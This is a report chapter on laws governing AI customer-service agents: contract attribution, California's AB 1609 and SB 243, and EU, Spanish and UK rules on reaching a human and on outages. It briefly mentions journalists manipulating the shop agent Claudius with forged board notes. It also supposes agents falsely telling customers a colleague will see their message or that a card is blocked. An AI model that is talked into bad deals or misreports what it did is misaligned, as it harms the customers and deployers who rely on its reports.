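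### Who answers for the agent

Anthropic slightly overstated the legal gap when it concluded from that trial that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but legislators can copy its text.

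Article 7 covers who is treated as acting when an automated system makes or carries out a contract. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market and supplied the money, so Luna's orders would almost certainly be attributed to Andon Labs. Project Vend is less clear, because Anthropic and Andon Labs ran it together. A supplier in that position would benefit from getting the buyer's name in writing.

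Attribution does not decide liability. Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

Suppose a restarted agent orders the same 30 cubes from a wholesaler twice. If both emails carry the number 1042, the wholesaler should probably have realised that the second was a mistake. Without a number, the wholesaler may think the shop meant to place both orders. The order number therefore helps the shop legally as well as technically. The other condition is harder for the shop to meet, because a company that restarts its agent without memory can reasonably expect duplicate orders.

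The same difficulty would arise with the journalists' forged board notes. The journalists knew that Anthropic had not meant to give everything away, but Anthropic had watched employees talk Claudius into bad deals for months and could hardly claim that another bad deal was unforeseeable. Anthropic would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on fraud or mistake, which Article 8 leaves in place.

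Businesses can also agree on their own rules for unexpected actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, 2026), but the institute had not approved the May draft. A customer buying one cube lacks the bargaining power to negotiate such rules and depends on consumer law, which the model law does not override.

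Article 10 prevents a company from escaping the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system. According to UNCITRAL's guide, breaking the law here includes failing to perform a binding contract. A shop whose agent lost track of the cube order is therefore in the same position as one whose clerk lost the order slip. The contract and the country's law, rather than the model law, determine whether the shop must deliver the cube or refund the $60.

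## A right to reach a human: California's laws of 2025 and 2026

Most US businesses have been free to decide whether to let customers talk to a person. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609 will require large businesses to connect customers to a human on request. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026. An earlier Californian law, SB 243 of 2025, requires chatbots that people use for companionship to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to outside help, whether or not they ask for it.

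### What AB 1609 requires

The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the US and protects customers whose account address is in California. A covered business must give these customers a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel it offers. It meets this duty if its system responds to commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests, so typing "human" should be enough.

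The business must then make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give the customer a specific time within one business day when a person will call. Once the customer is connected, the business must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and all holds, waits and escalation queues under an hour in total.

A business must offer a person only during regular business hours, which the law describes as ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. If the business closes its service desk on weekends, a customer locked out of an account on Friday night may have no right to a person until Monday. The business may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. If the business sells online and has a customer-service phone line, it must post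 the number clearly on its website.

The exemptions are broad. The law does not cover free services, even those with a paid upgrade, or lines reserved for other businesses. Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state regulator's own rules. Hospitals are exempt for almost all communications about care, including billing and insurance. Credit reporting agencies are also exempt. The exemptions for hospitals and credit reporting agencies fit badly with the case for the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists healthcare and disputed debts among the matters where being stuck with a chatbot does the most harm.

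The law also doesn't require that the person who answers can solve the problem or has seen the conversation so far. In Alibaba's trial, a customer with an incomplete refund had to explain the problem again to the worker who took over. A California business could connect a customer within 15 minutes, make them repeat everything and still comply.

### Who enforces it

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

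The text does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a business makes no real effort to staff its phones, and 1,000 customers wait too long on the same day. If each customer counts separately, the maximum penalty is just under $10 million, about 2% of revenue for the smallest business covered. If the whole day counts as one violation, the maximum is $5,000, a negligible amount for a business that size. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition to the bill. In a letter of 15 June, CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to rule out counting by customer or by call and to give businesses a chance to correct a first violation. The final text includes neither change.

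Prosecutors may also find it hard to discover violations. The bill that Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced in January 2026 called for "tracking mechanisms" to ensure compliance, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The final law does not require businesses to record or publish waiting times, so prosecutors will depend largely on complaints.

### From five minutes to fifteen

When the bill was introduced, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) promised customers a live representative within five minutes, by chat or phone. That promise changed across the versions of the bill that CalMatters collected.

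| Version | Reaching a person | When the business is excused |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Within five minutes, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. daily | Emergencies that threaten public safety, including "widespread" IT outages |
| 14 April | Good faith effort to connect within 15 minutes | Unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control |
| 10 June | As before, but the business may offer an appointment, normally within an hour | As before; reasonable standards now count as good faith |
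| 25 June | Good faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day | As before |
| 13 August | As before | As before, plus "extraordinary or emergency situations", including IT outages |

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sponsored the bill. The union argued that customers stuck in loops of scripted replies could lose access to services they need for their health or work, and that AI was displacing the employees who could help them. The union has an interest in those jobs, but customers' complaints do not depend on that interest. After the Assembly passed the bill in May, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) said delays can affect things such as medications, travel arrangements and utility accounts.

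Committees in both houses relied on surveys. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively and 88% preferred to talk to a human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says "everybody hates" such chatbots and cites a survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only about 28% of that group would wait more than five minutes. If people behave as they said they would, many who want a human will give up before the 15 minutes are over. Both surveys predate the current models and record opinions, not whether customers got their problems solved.

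The five-minute version drew strong opposition. In April, CalChamber (2026) objected that the bill would never allow a customer to be on hold for more than five minutes at a time or ten in total, and that it seemed to force online companies to open phone lines. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted in its comment *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that reaching a human can be difficult, but considered the time limits too rigid.

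By June the main objection was that demand fluctuates. CalChamber argued that call volume, emergencies and fraud checks all affect waiting times, and that a business might have to staff "for peak demand conditions at all times" unless it could offer callbacks or appointments. It also feared that a uniform limit would, for example, stop utilities from answering safety calls before routine questions.

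This is a good argument against a strict limit. Staffing for the worst hour can cancel the whole saving from an AI agent, as the example of a two-hour outage showed. The argument is much weaker against the final law, which lets a business respond to a report of a stolen card immediately and offer someone with a billing question a time the next morning. Ten days after CalChamber's letter, the bill's deadline for such appointments changed from about an hour to one business day.

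Internet Works, an association of online companies, also warned that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all of them, so companies would avoid useful AI. The final law doesn't create that incentive, because every business above the revenue threshold must let customers reach a person, whether or not it has a chatbot.

The April version required the business to estimate the wait and let the customer choose between text, email and phone. Both requirements were useful to customers, but they had been removed by 25 June. An estimate is especially useful during an outage, when a customer has to decide whether to stay in the queue or come back tomorrow.

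An August change to a date in AB 1609 may matter more. The law does not require a business without a phone line to open one, provided that customers can reach a person promptly in some other way. The June versions applied this exemption to businesses without phone service on 1 January 2026. The final law moves the date to 1 January 2027, so a company could close its phone line after the governor signed the bill and still qualify. If its chat platform then fails, customers may have no other way to reach its staff.

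### What counts as good faith

A business satisfies the "good faith effort" requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. It can therefore miss the 15-minute target and still obey the law, which makes the target, in site reliability engineering terms, more like an internal objective than a contractual promise.

Suppose a company has enough staff to answer 95% of requests within 15 minutes on a normal day, and a written plan for borrowing employees from other departments when the queue grows. It probably has a good defence if an unusual day overwhelms it. A company would struggle to show that its standards were meant to achieve compliance if its own forecasts showed 40-minute waits every Monday and it neither added staff nor offered appointments.

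CalChamber wanted to remove the words "designed and intended" because a court might have to investigate what a business had meant to do, but the Legislature kept them. Such investigations would cause disputes. Without those words, though, a company could more easily argue that an hour's wait is commercially reasonable because its competitors' customers also wait an hour.

The law is harder to apply to a company that meets the limit in ordinary weeks but has no plan for when its AI agent fails. The phrase "commercially reasonable" suggests a comparison with similar businesses. If few of them keep reserve staff, having none may look reasonable. A prosecutor could reply that a standard that works only while the agent is running was not designed to achieve compliance when the agent fails. No court has yet considered the question, and the law gives no examples.

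The good-faith clause protects a business only where the law requires an effort, namely on the time to reach a person and the time on hold. It doesn't protect a company that gives customers no way to ask for a person, hides its phone number or presents its chatbot as an employee. Those practices break the law in every situation except those that excuse a business from the whole law.

### When an outage excuses the business

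AB 1609 excuses a business that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control. It also excuses a business that cannot comply because of "extraordinary or emergency situations", examples of which include power emergencies and "information technology or telecommunications outages". The failure of an AI agent could well be such an outage, so customers may lose the right to reach a human when the agent is down and they have nobody else to ask.

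In June 2026, a fault at OpenAI disrupted Zendesk's agents. A business that rents a model can't predict when its supplier will fail, but it can expect some failures, since even a promise of 99.9% uptime allows for them. A prosecutor could therefore argue that such failures are not "unforeseen", and that the business controls its own standby systems and staffing even though the supplier's servers are beyond its control. If the law contained only the first excuse, a business with no fallback would have a weak case.

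The second excuse has neither condition. Read literally, it could cover an outage that the business expected or that its own engineers caused with a faulty update. A prosecutor's best reply is that an outage counts only if it is an "extraordinary or emergency" situation, like the power emergencies listed beside it. By that test, a 42-minute fault of a kind that happens most months would not qualify. The business would answer that the Legislature named outages as an example and did not limit them by size or cause.

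The bill's history favours the business. In March the excuse covered outages only if they were "widespread", and listed them among conditions that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The April version dropped the mention of outages. In June CalChamber asked lawmakers to restore it as an example of unforeseen circumstances beyond a business's control. On 13 August lawmakers went further than CalChamber had asked and gave outages their own paragraph, without "widespread" or the threat to public safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee's list of that day's amendments, which CalMatters reproduces, does not mention this change, though it ends with "other minor, technical changes", so it gives a court little evidence of the lawmakers' reasons.

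A business must still show that the outage caused its inability to comply. If only the chatbot has failed and the phones still work, but the business has too few staff to connect people within 15 minutes, the delay is due partly to the outage and partly to the decision to employ so few people. The law also doesn't say when the excuse ends. In the earlier staffing example, a two-hour stoppage left a queue that took 28 hours to clear, and the business could claim that the outage caused every late answer in those 28 hours.

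| What fails | Can customers still reach staff? | Likely position under AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplier | Yes, but slowly | Uncertain: the business will blame the outage, a prosecutor the staffing |
| The phone and chat systems | No | Probably excused |
| The button that transfers a chat to staff | Only by another route | Depends on whether a software bug counts as an "outage" |
| The quality of the agent's answers | Yes | No excuse, but no duty to provide a person until the customer asks |

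Lawmakers had a sensible reason for some exemption, because a blackout or a cyberattack can close a call centre and a fine would not reopen it. But the law already allows an appointment within one business day, which makes short outages manageable. A business whose agent fails for 42 minutes could collect phone numbers through a form on its website and call people the next morning. The Legislature could have suspended the 15-minute limit during an outage and kept the duty to offer an appointment. As it stands, a business that relies on the exemption doesn't have to call anyone back or even tell customers what has happened.

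### Help that the user has not asked for

AB 1609 doesn't cover a customer who needs a person but doesn't ask for one. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires a referral as soon as the user expresses suicidal thoughts. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations.

The operator must not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three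 hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. AB 1609 does not offer individuals this remedy.

The two laws also treat a missing safeguard differently. Under SB 243, an operator without a protocol may not let the chatbot talk to users. If the software that detects suicidal messages broke down, the law, read strictly, would require the operator to switch off the chatbot until the software was repaired. An operator could reply that it still maintained a protocol, which had failed temporarily. Under AB 1609, a business can keep selling during an outage even if no customer can reach its staff.

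A referral is escalation without a handoff, because the user gets a phone number and has to make the call. That may be difficult for someone in a crisis. A direct transfer would help more, but the operator would need the user's agreement and a crisis service with enough staff to take the calls.

There is little evidence yet about how well these referrals work. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. That figure will not show how many users called a hotline, whether anyone answered, or how many users in danger received no notice. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages could give an answer that went against the company's safeguards. Companion chatbots encourage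 long conversations, so an operator that tests its protocol only on opening messages could miss this failure.

SB 243 does not cover a bot that a business uses only for customer service. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies Deploying*, written before the governor signed the law, warned that a bot with wider functions might count as a companion. If a man tells a lender's customer-service chatbot that his debts make him want to die, SB 243 probably doesn't require a referral. AB 1609 requires the lender to bring in a person only if he asks for one, though a careful lender would do so without being asked.

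### Airlines and New York City

Airlines in the US already have a duty to provide human help, under a law that Congress passed in May 2024 and that took effect 120 days later, in September. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires an airline that sells tickets for scheduled flights on aircraft with 30 or more seats to maintain a phone line with live agents, or a chat or monitored text number through which customers can reach one. The service must be free and "available at all times".

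The section has no exception for outages or emergencies. An airline that offers only chat breaks the literal terms of the rule whenever the chat platform fails, so it has a reason to keep a phone line too. A traveller whose flight is cancelled at 2 a.m. is better protected than a Californian shopper, whose rights depend on business hours.

The federal rule does not set a maximum wait in minutes. An airline's chat must connect customers "within a reasonable time, to the greatest extent practicable", and the section sets no limit for the phone line. An airline with agents on duty could therefore claim to comply even with a four-hour queue. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to make any further rules that are necessary, which could include a maximum wait.

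New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that also covers bad answers. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose automated customer service and give customers the option of talking to a person. The automated system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without giving irrelevant or incorrect information or repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) adds that a business would have to connect people to a human quickly if its chatbot could not fulfil their requests.

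California's governor had signed AB 1609 three weeks before Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration called New York's proposal the first of its kind in the country, so the proposal's right to a human was not new. Its requirement about answers does go further than AB 1609, which does not penalise a business whose chatbot gives a wrong refund deadline, as long as customers can ask for a person. A customer who believes the wrong deadline has no reason to ask. Under New York's proposal, the wrong answer could be a violation. The city would have to decide how many mistakes to tolerate, because no current agent is always right.

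Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, said companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he expected AI to make this worse. Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, says the proposal would require a simple way to reach a human representative. A separate City Council bill with 14 sponsors would require large private businesses to let customers connect to a human agent, according to intro.nyc's *Recent Legislation Changes*.

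## European Union rules on human contact

California's AB 1609 will let customers of most large businesses ask for a person, whatever they are buying. European Union law gives consumers a comparable right mainly when they buy financial services at a distance, usually online or by phone. The right comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which each member state must turn into national law and which applies from 19 June 2026. For most other purchases, EU law requires only that customers can contact the seller quickly and communicate with it efficiently, which a seller may be able to arrange without a person.

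### Before the contract and after it

The directive adds an Article 16d to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive. If a trader uses online tools, the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* gives the consumer "a right to request and to obtain human intervention" before the contract, and "in justified cases" afterwards. The person must speak the language the trader used for the information it gave before the sale. The word "obtain" makes this stricter than AB 1609, which requires only a good-faith effort to connect the customer, so a bank that accepts requests for a person but has no staff to answer them has not met its duty.

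The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which guide how courts read its articles, describe the tools as fully automated ones, such as chatbots and "roboadvice" (financial advice from software). Human help should be free and available during the trader's business hours. After the contract is concluded, it should not place an undue burden on the trader. The recitals suggest that a renewal, major difficulties for the consumer or a need to have the terms explained could justify help at that stage.

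Suppose a woman wants to open a savings account through a bank's AI agent and does not understand the charge for early withdrawal. She can insist on talking to an employee before she signs. If the agent blocks her from withdrawing her savings six months later, that is probably a major difficulty, and she can again insist on talking to an employee. If she only wants to know why her interest is €12 lower than she expected, the bank could reply that the agent's explanation is enough.

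The right is therefore strongest before she signs, when she needs it least because she can still go to another bank and this one has a commercial reason to answer her. After she signs, the bank has her money. She can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason, but most problems with a savings account will appear later.

Another provision may weaken her position further, because it applies the directive's rules only to the initial agreement when a series of operations follows. The recitals give opening a bank account as an example of an initial agreement, and depositing or withdrawing money as examples of operations. A bank could therefore argue that the rules do not cover a dispute about one withdrawal. A customer locked out of the whole account has a better case, since her problem is with the agreement itself.

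Article 16d sets no maximum wait, but it puts the burden of proof on the trader. A bank should therefore record when each customer asked for a person and when one joined. A regulator could use those records to find long waits that nobody had complained about.

### Which purchases count

The directive applies to financial services that more specific EU laws do not cover. If another EU law regulates how a firm must explain a product, only that law's rules on explanations apply. The recitals name the 2014 and 2016 laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, lists the Consumer Credit Directive as a separate source of a right to human intervention.

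| What the consumer buys online | Right to a person |
|---|---|
| An ordinary savings account | Probably under Article 16d |
| A consumer loan | Under the Consumer Credit Directive |
| A mortgage, investment or home insurance | Probably not under Article 16d, because other EU laws cover explanations |
| A coat | None under this directive |

The result is odd because home insurance can be harder to understand than a savings account. It arose because lawmakers wanted to avoid two sets of rules for one product, not because they judged which customers most need human contact.

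Press reports have made the right sound broader than it is. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, told Irish shoppers that they would soon have a right to speak to someone over the phone. The directive does not apply to someone returning a coat, and even a bank would not have to offer a phone call, because it could comply by having an employee take over the chat.

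### What happens in an outage

Article 16d makes no exception for outages and imposes no special duty during them. If a bank's chatbot fails during working hours, a customer partway through an application can still demand a person, even if the bank's supplier caused the failure. If the failure also stops the bank's staff from answering, national law would have to determine whether the bank has an excuse. Separate EU rules cover the resilience of banks' computer systems.

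The directive is much stricter about the function for withdrawing from online contracts. Anyone who makes a contract online and has a right to withdraw from it must be able to do so through a clearly labelled function on the website or app, which must be "continuously available" throughout the withdrawal period. This applies to ordinary goods as well as financial services. Read literally, the directive rules out even 99.9% availability, which would mean about 20 minutes of downtime over 14 days.

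A deployer could let its AI agent accept withdrawals, but it should also offer a plain form that works without the model supplier. The trader must acknowledge the withdrawal without undue delay and state when the consumer submitted it. If the form is down on the last day, the consumer can still withdraw by another means, such as email, because the withdrawal function adds to the existing methods.

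### Late national laws

Member states had until 19 December 2025 to pass their laws, according to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance*. The European Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step in infringement proceedings, to the 21 of 27 states that had not reported complete legislation, Cyprus News Agency reports. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026) dates the letters to 30 January 2026.

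Delay matters because consumers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank. Until national law contains the right, a customer stuck with a chatbot has little to rely on, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

Germany's parliament passed its act on the day of the deadline and scheduled most of it to take effect on 19 June 2026, according to CMS's *Changes to consumer law for retailers, financiers, and insurers*. Germany was still among the 21 countries that received a letter. The law firm Heuking (2026) says German financial firms must give their explanations on a durable medium, a form the customer can keep, such as an email. An employee who explains a contract by phone may therefore have to follow up in writing.

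Ireland also missed the June date. Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules* reports that the finance minister signed the regulations on 30 June, while Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) gives the date as 3 July. The right to human contact applies when a consumer is making a purchase and, in certain cases, after the contract is signed. Mason Hayes & Curran advises firms to give chatbot users a clear route to a live representative and to train the staff who will answer.

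In the Law Society of Ireland's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases*, minister Simon Harris says online customers should have the same protections as those who buy in person. But unlike customers in a branch, who can see whether anyone is at the counter, online customers may wait without knowing whether a person will come.

The Irish regulations do not add a time limit for human intervention. The directive allows member states to specify how traders must give explanations, but Arthur Cox (2026), another law firm, notes that the regulations do not address this option. It is doubtful whether a country could use the option to make traders provide a person within, say, ten minutes, because the option refers to explanations, not human intervention, and the directive generally bars countries from adding their own rules on matters it already covers.

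Ireland went beyond the EU minimum on penalties by making breaches of several duties criminal offences. Arthur Cox's examples include the duties on information, cancellation and online interfaces, but not the duty to provide a person. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission can enforce the new rules, as can the Central Bank of Ireland in certain cases.

### Amazon and the telephone number

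The leading judgment on human contact for goods and most other services is case C-649/17, which did not concern AI. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Amazon EU because its German website did not show customers a phone number clearly enough before they ordered. Customers could instead click through to a page that offered email, chat or a callback. The federation wanted a number displayed, as German law then required, but Amazon considered its other channels sufficient.

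The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, largely accepted Amazon's view in July 2019. It held that a trader does not always need a phone line and may use other means, such as a contact form, chat or callback, if they let consumers make contact quickly and communicate efficiently. The judges thought it would be disproportionate to require every trader to provide a phone number unconditionally, particularly small traders that sell online to keep their costs down.

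That argument is reasonable for a shop with two employees, but it also suited Amazon, which could easily afford a phone line. AB 1609 avoids the problem by covering only large businesses. The EU test applies to traders of every size, so it has to be loose enough for the smallest to meet.

Amendments that took effect in May 2022 require traders to give both a phone number and an email address before a distance sale. The test of quick contact and efficient communication remains, and it covers any additional online channel, such as chat. The rule does not specify whether a person or a machine must answer. Article 16a, which covers financial services, has looser wording. It requires a trader to give its phone number and email address "or details of any other means of communication", all of which must pass the same test.

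An AI agent easily satisfies the first half of the test, quick contact, because it replies in seconds at any hour. The second half, efficient communication, is harder to satisfy. If a customer asks ten times to return a coat and gets the same three options each time, the communication is not efficient, however quickly the agent replies.

The test therefore requires a person only indirectly, when the agent cannot deal with the matter. A trader whose agent reliably handles returns, complaints and unusual requests could argue that it does not need to provide human contact. The 2019 judgment does not settle this, because the Court approved chat as a channel without considering whether software alone could run it. There is also no threshold for how often an agent may fail, so a national judge would have to decide whether one that fails one customer in 20 still provides efficient communication.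 The answer should depend partly on whether that customer can reach a person by phone.

Article 16a also requires that consumers be able to keep any written correspondence with a financial trader on a durable medium. A bank's chatbot should therefore let customers save the conversation, so that they do not have to rely on a screenshot as Jake Moffatt did.

The general rule does not specifically address outages. A seller whose chat fails for an hour while its phones and email still work probably complies. A seller that routes chat, calls and email to the same AI agent nominally offers three channels, but all three fail when the agent does.

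### No right across sectors

The European Commission's 2024 review of EU consumer law, the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, found that consumers have no cross-sector right to insist on a human when they deal with a business's AI chatbot, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

Two other EU laws fill small parts of the gap. Inside Privacy explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human review of decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects can use this right, but a customer whom a chatbot misinforms about a return deadline probably cannot, because the chatbot has only given information, not made a decision about the customer. The AI Act requires providers, from August 2026, to ensure that people know they are dealing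 with AI unless this is obvious, but this does not give them a right to speak to a person.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed consumer rules for every sector. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and so avoid the delays that held up the right to a human in financial services. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

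According to the Commission's memorandum, the new rules cover dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users), influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that push people to spend more, addictive design, price marketing and fairness in contracts. The list does not mention human contact or outages, though "fairness in contracts" is broad enough to include a right to contact a person.

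The proposal covers AI agents, but perhaps not the kind that answers a shop's customers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) includes "AI agents acting on people's behalf" among the problems the proposal tackles. That describes software that shops for a consumer, whereas a customer stuck in a loop is dealing with the seller's agent. On the day the proposal appeared, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and left open whether it can give consumers a high level of protection in relation to AI agents.

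Its general ban on deceptive design could still help some customers. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An agent that says "I have passed this to a colleague" when no colleague will see the message is likely to deceive customers, as is a button marked "talk to a person" that opens another chatbot. But a company that openly admits it has no human staff is not deceiving customers, so Article 10 would not require it to hire any.

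Existing law already covers some of the same conduct. Disproportionate barriers to using a contractual right, such as the right to cancel, can count as an aggressive practice under the directive that the proposal would replace, and the Commission intends to keep those rules. The new act would also let the Commission itself fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A national authority may have little interest in one customer's failed chat, but the Commission might act if the same agent obstructed cancellations across the EU.

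The Commission also proposed to amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains both Article 16d and the general rule on contact details. It describes the amendments as targeted changes to reduce paperwork for traders while maintaining consumer protection, so they are unlikely to add a costly new right to contact a person. One amendment would remove Article 16e, which bans dark patterns in distance contracts for financial services, because the general ban would cover the same practices. Removing Article 16e would not by itself affect the right to human intervention in Article 16d.

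Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The same criticism fits Article 16d, because a customer has to know about the right, ask for a person and, after the sale, show that the case is justified.

### Spain's three minutes

Spain's Law 10/2025, of 26 December 2025, applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as water, energy and telecommunications. Customers can ask for a person, and a company may not rely on automated answering alone. Companies must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and resolve most complaints within 15 working days. The law took effect at the end of December 2025, but companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt.

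The three-minute limit is a fifth of California's 15 minutes, and compliance with a percentage is easier to check than good faith. The percentage also works like a service level objective with an error budget of 5%. If a company receives 3,000 calls a day, or 90,000 in 30 days, it may answer 4,500 of them late. If its AI agent fails for a whole day and all 3,000 callers wait an hour, the company can still meet a monthly target with 1,500 late answers to spare. The same failure would clearly breach a daily target. The target therefore protects customers during an outage only if it is measured over a short enough period.

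The Spanish law requires providers of basic services to offer help around the clock when the supply itself, such as electricity or water, is interrupted. This duty does not cover failures of the software that answers the phone, although a power cut could also disable that software.

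## Rules for the outage itself: impact tolerances in UK banking

UK financial regulators deal directly with service interruptions, whereas Spain's law sets a target for answering calls. A bank must decide in advance how long its customers can go without each essential service and make sure it can restore the service in that time. The rules come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The rules predate today's AI agents but apply whatever technology a bank uses.

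### What a bank must decide in advance

A bank starts by listing its important business services. The FCA's *Operational resilience* describes these as services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers and markets. A service here is something a customer would recognise, such as making a payment, rather than a database or a chatbot. Harm is intolerable if customers cannot easily recover from it. For example, a house buyer may lose the house if a payment fails on completion day, while being unable to see a balance for an hour is only an inconvenience.

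For each service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it considers tolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the bank can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Unlike a service level objective, which limits total failure over a period, a tolerance applies to a single disruption, which the bank assumes has already begun.

The bank then maps everything the service needs, including what its suppliers provide, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. It records the results in a self-assessment, which the PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) covers in a separate chapter. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022. According to the FCA's *PS21/3 Building operational resilience*, firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the mapping and testing and be able to stay within their tolerances.

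Banks set their own tolerances. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* defends this by noting that firms' clients differ in nature and number, so two firms may reasonably set different limits for similar services. That is fair, but it also lets a bank choose a limit it can easily meet. Banks do not have to publish their tolerances, so customers cannot compare them, and supervisors are the only outside check.

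### Two hours to stop a stolen card

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent take reports of stolen cards and sets an impact tolerance of two hours. The important business service is stopping the card, and the agent is one way to provide it. UK payment law separately requires banks to let customers report a stolen card at any time, and the tolerance does not suspend that duty.

| What the bank maps | In this case |
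|---|---|
| People | Staff on duty on a Saturday night, and the manager who can order a switch to the fallback |
| Processes | Checking who the customer is, blocking the card, sending a new one |
| Technology | The phone and chat systems, the language model, the card system that carries out the block |
| Facilities | The call centre, and the data centres that house the model and its standby |
| Information | The security details that staff need when the agent is down |

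On a busy Saturday night, 300 customers an hour report a stolen card. The model supplier fails, and the reports go to 12 employees who can each handle ten an hour. The queue grows by 180 people an hour. After 80 minutes it contains 240 people, which is two hours' work for the staff, so anyone who calls later waits longer than the bank's two-hour tolerance. The bank therefore has 80 minutes to start its fallback.

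The fallback should not need a language model. The bank could offer a button in its app that freezes the card, and a keypad menu on its phone line for customers whose phone was stolen with the card and who are calling from a borrowed one. If four in five customers use these, only 60 an hour need an employee. If the bank switches to the fallback after 40 minutes, 120 people are waiting by then, and nobody waits more than an hour.

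A harder test combines the failure with a surge in reports. If thieves steal card details from a large retailer while the agent is down, reports might jump to 3,000 an hour. Even if four in five customers use the button or the menu, 600 an hour would still need an employee, and the 12 employees can handle only 120 between them. The bank could prepare by working out how to find and block every card used at the retailer without waiting for customers to report them.

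The bank should also test a case in which the agent tells customers their cards are blocked when they aren't. No queue forms, so nobody orders a switch, and the two hours may pass before anyone notices. To detect this, ordinary software could report a dummy card as stolen every five minutes and check in the card system whether it was blocked.

Finally, the bank has to prepare what it will tell customers, such as a recorded message with the number for the keypad menu. California's AB 1609 excuses a business during some outages, but a UK bank has to plan for them.

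### Barclays, 31 January 2025

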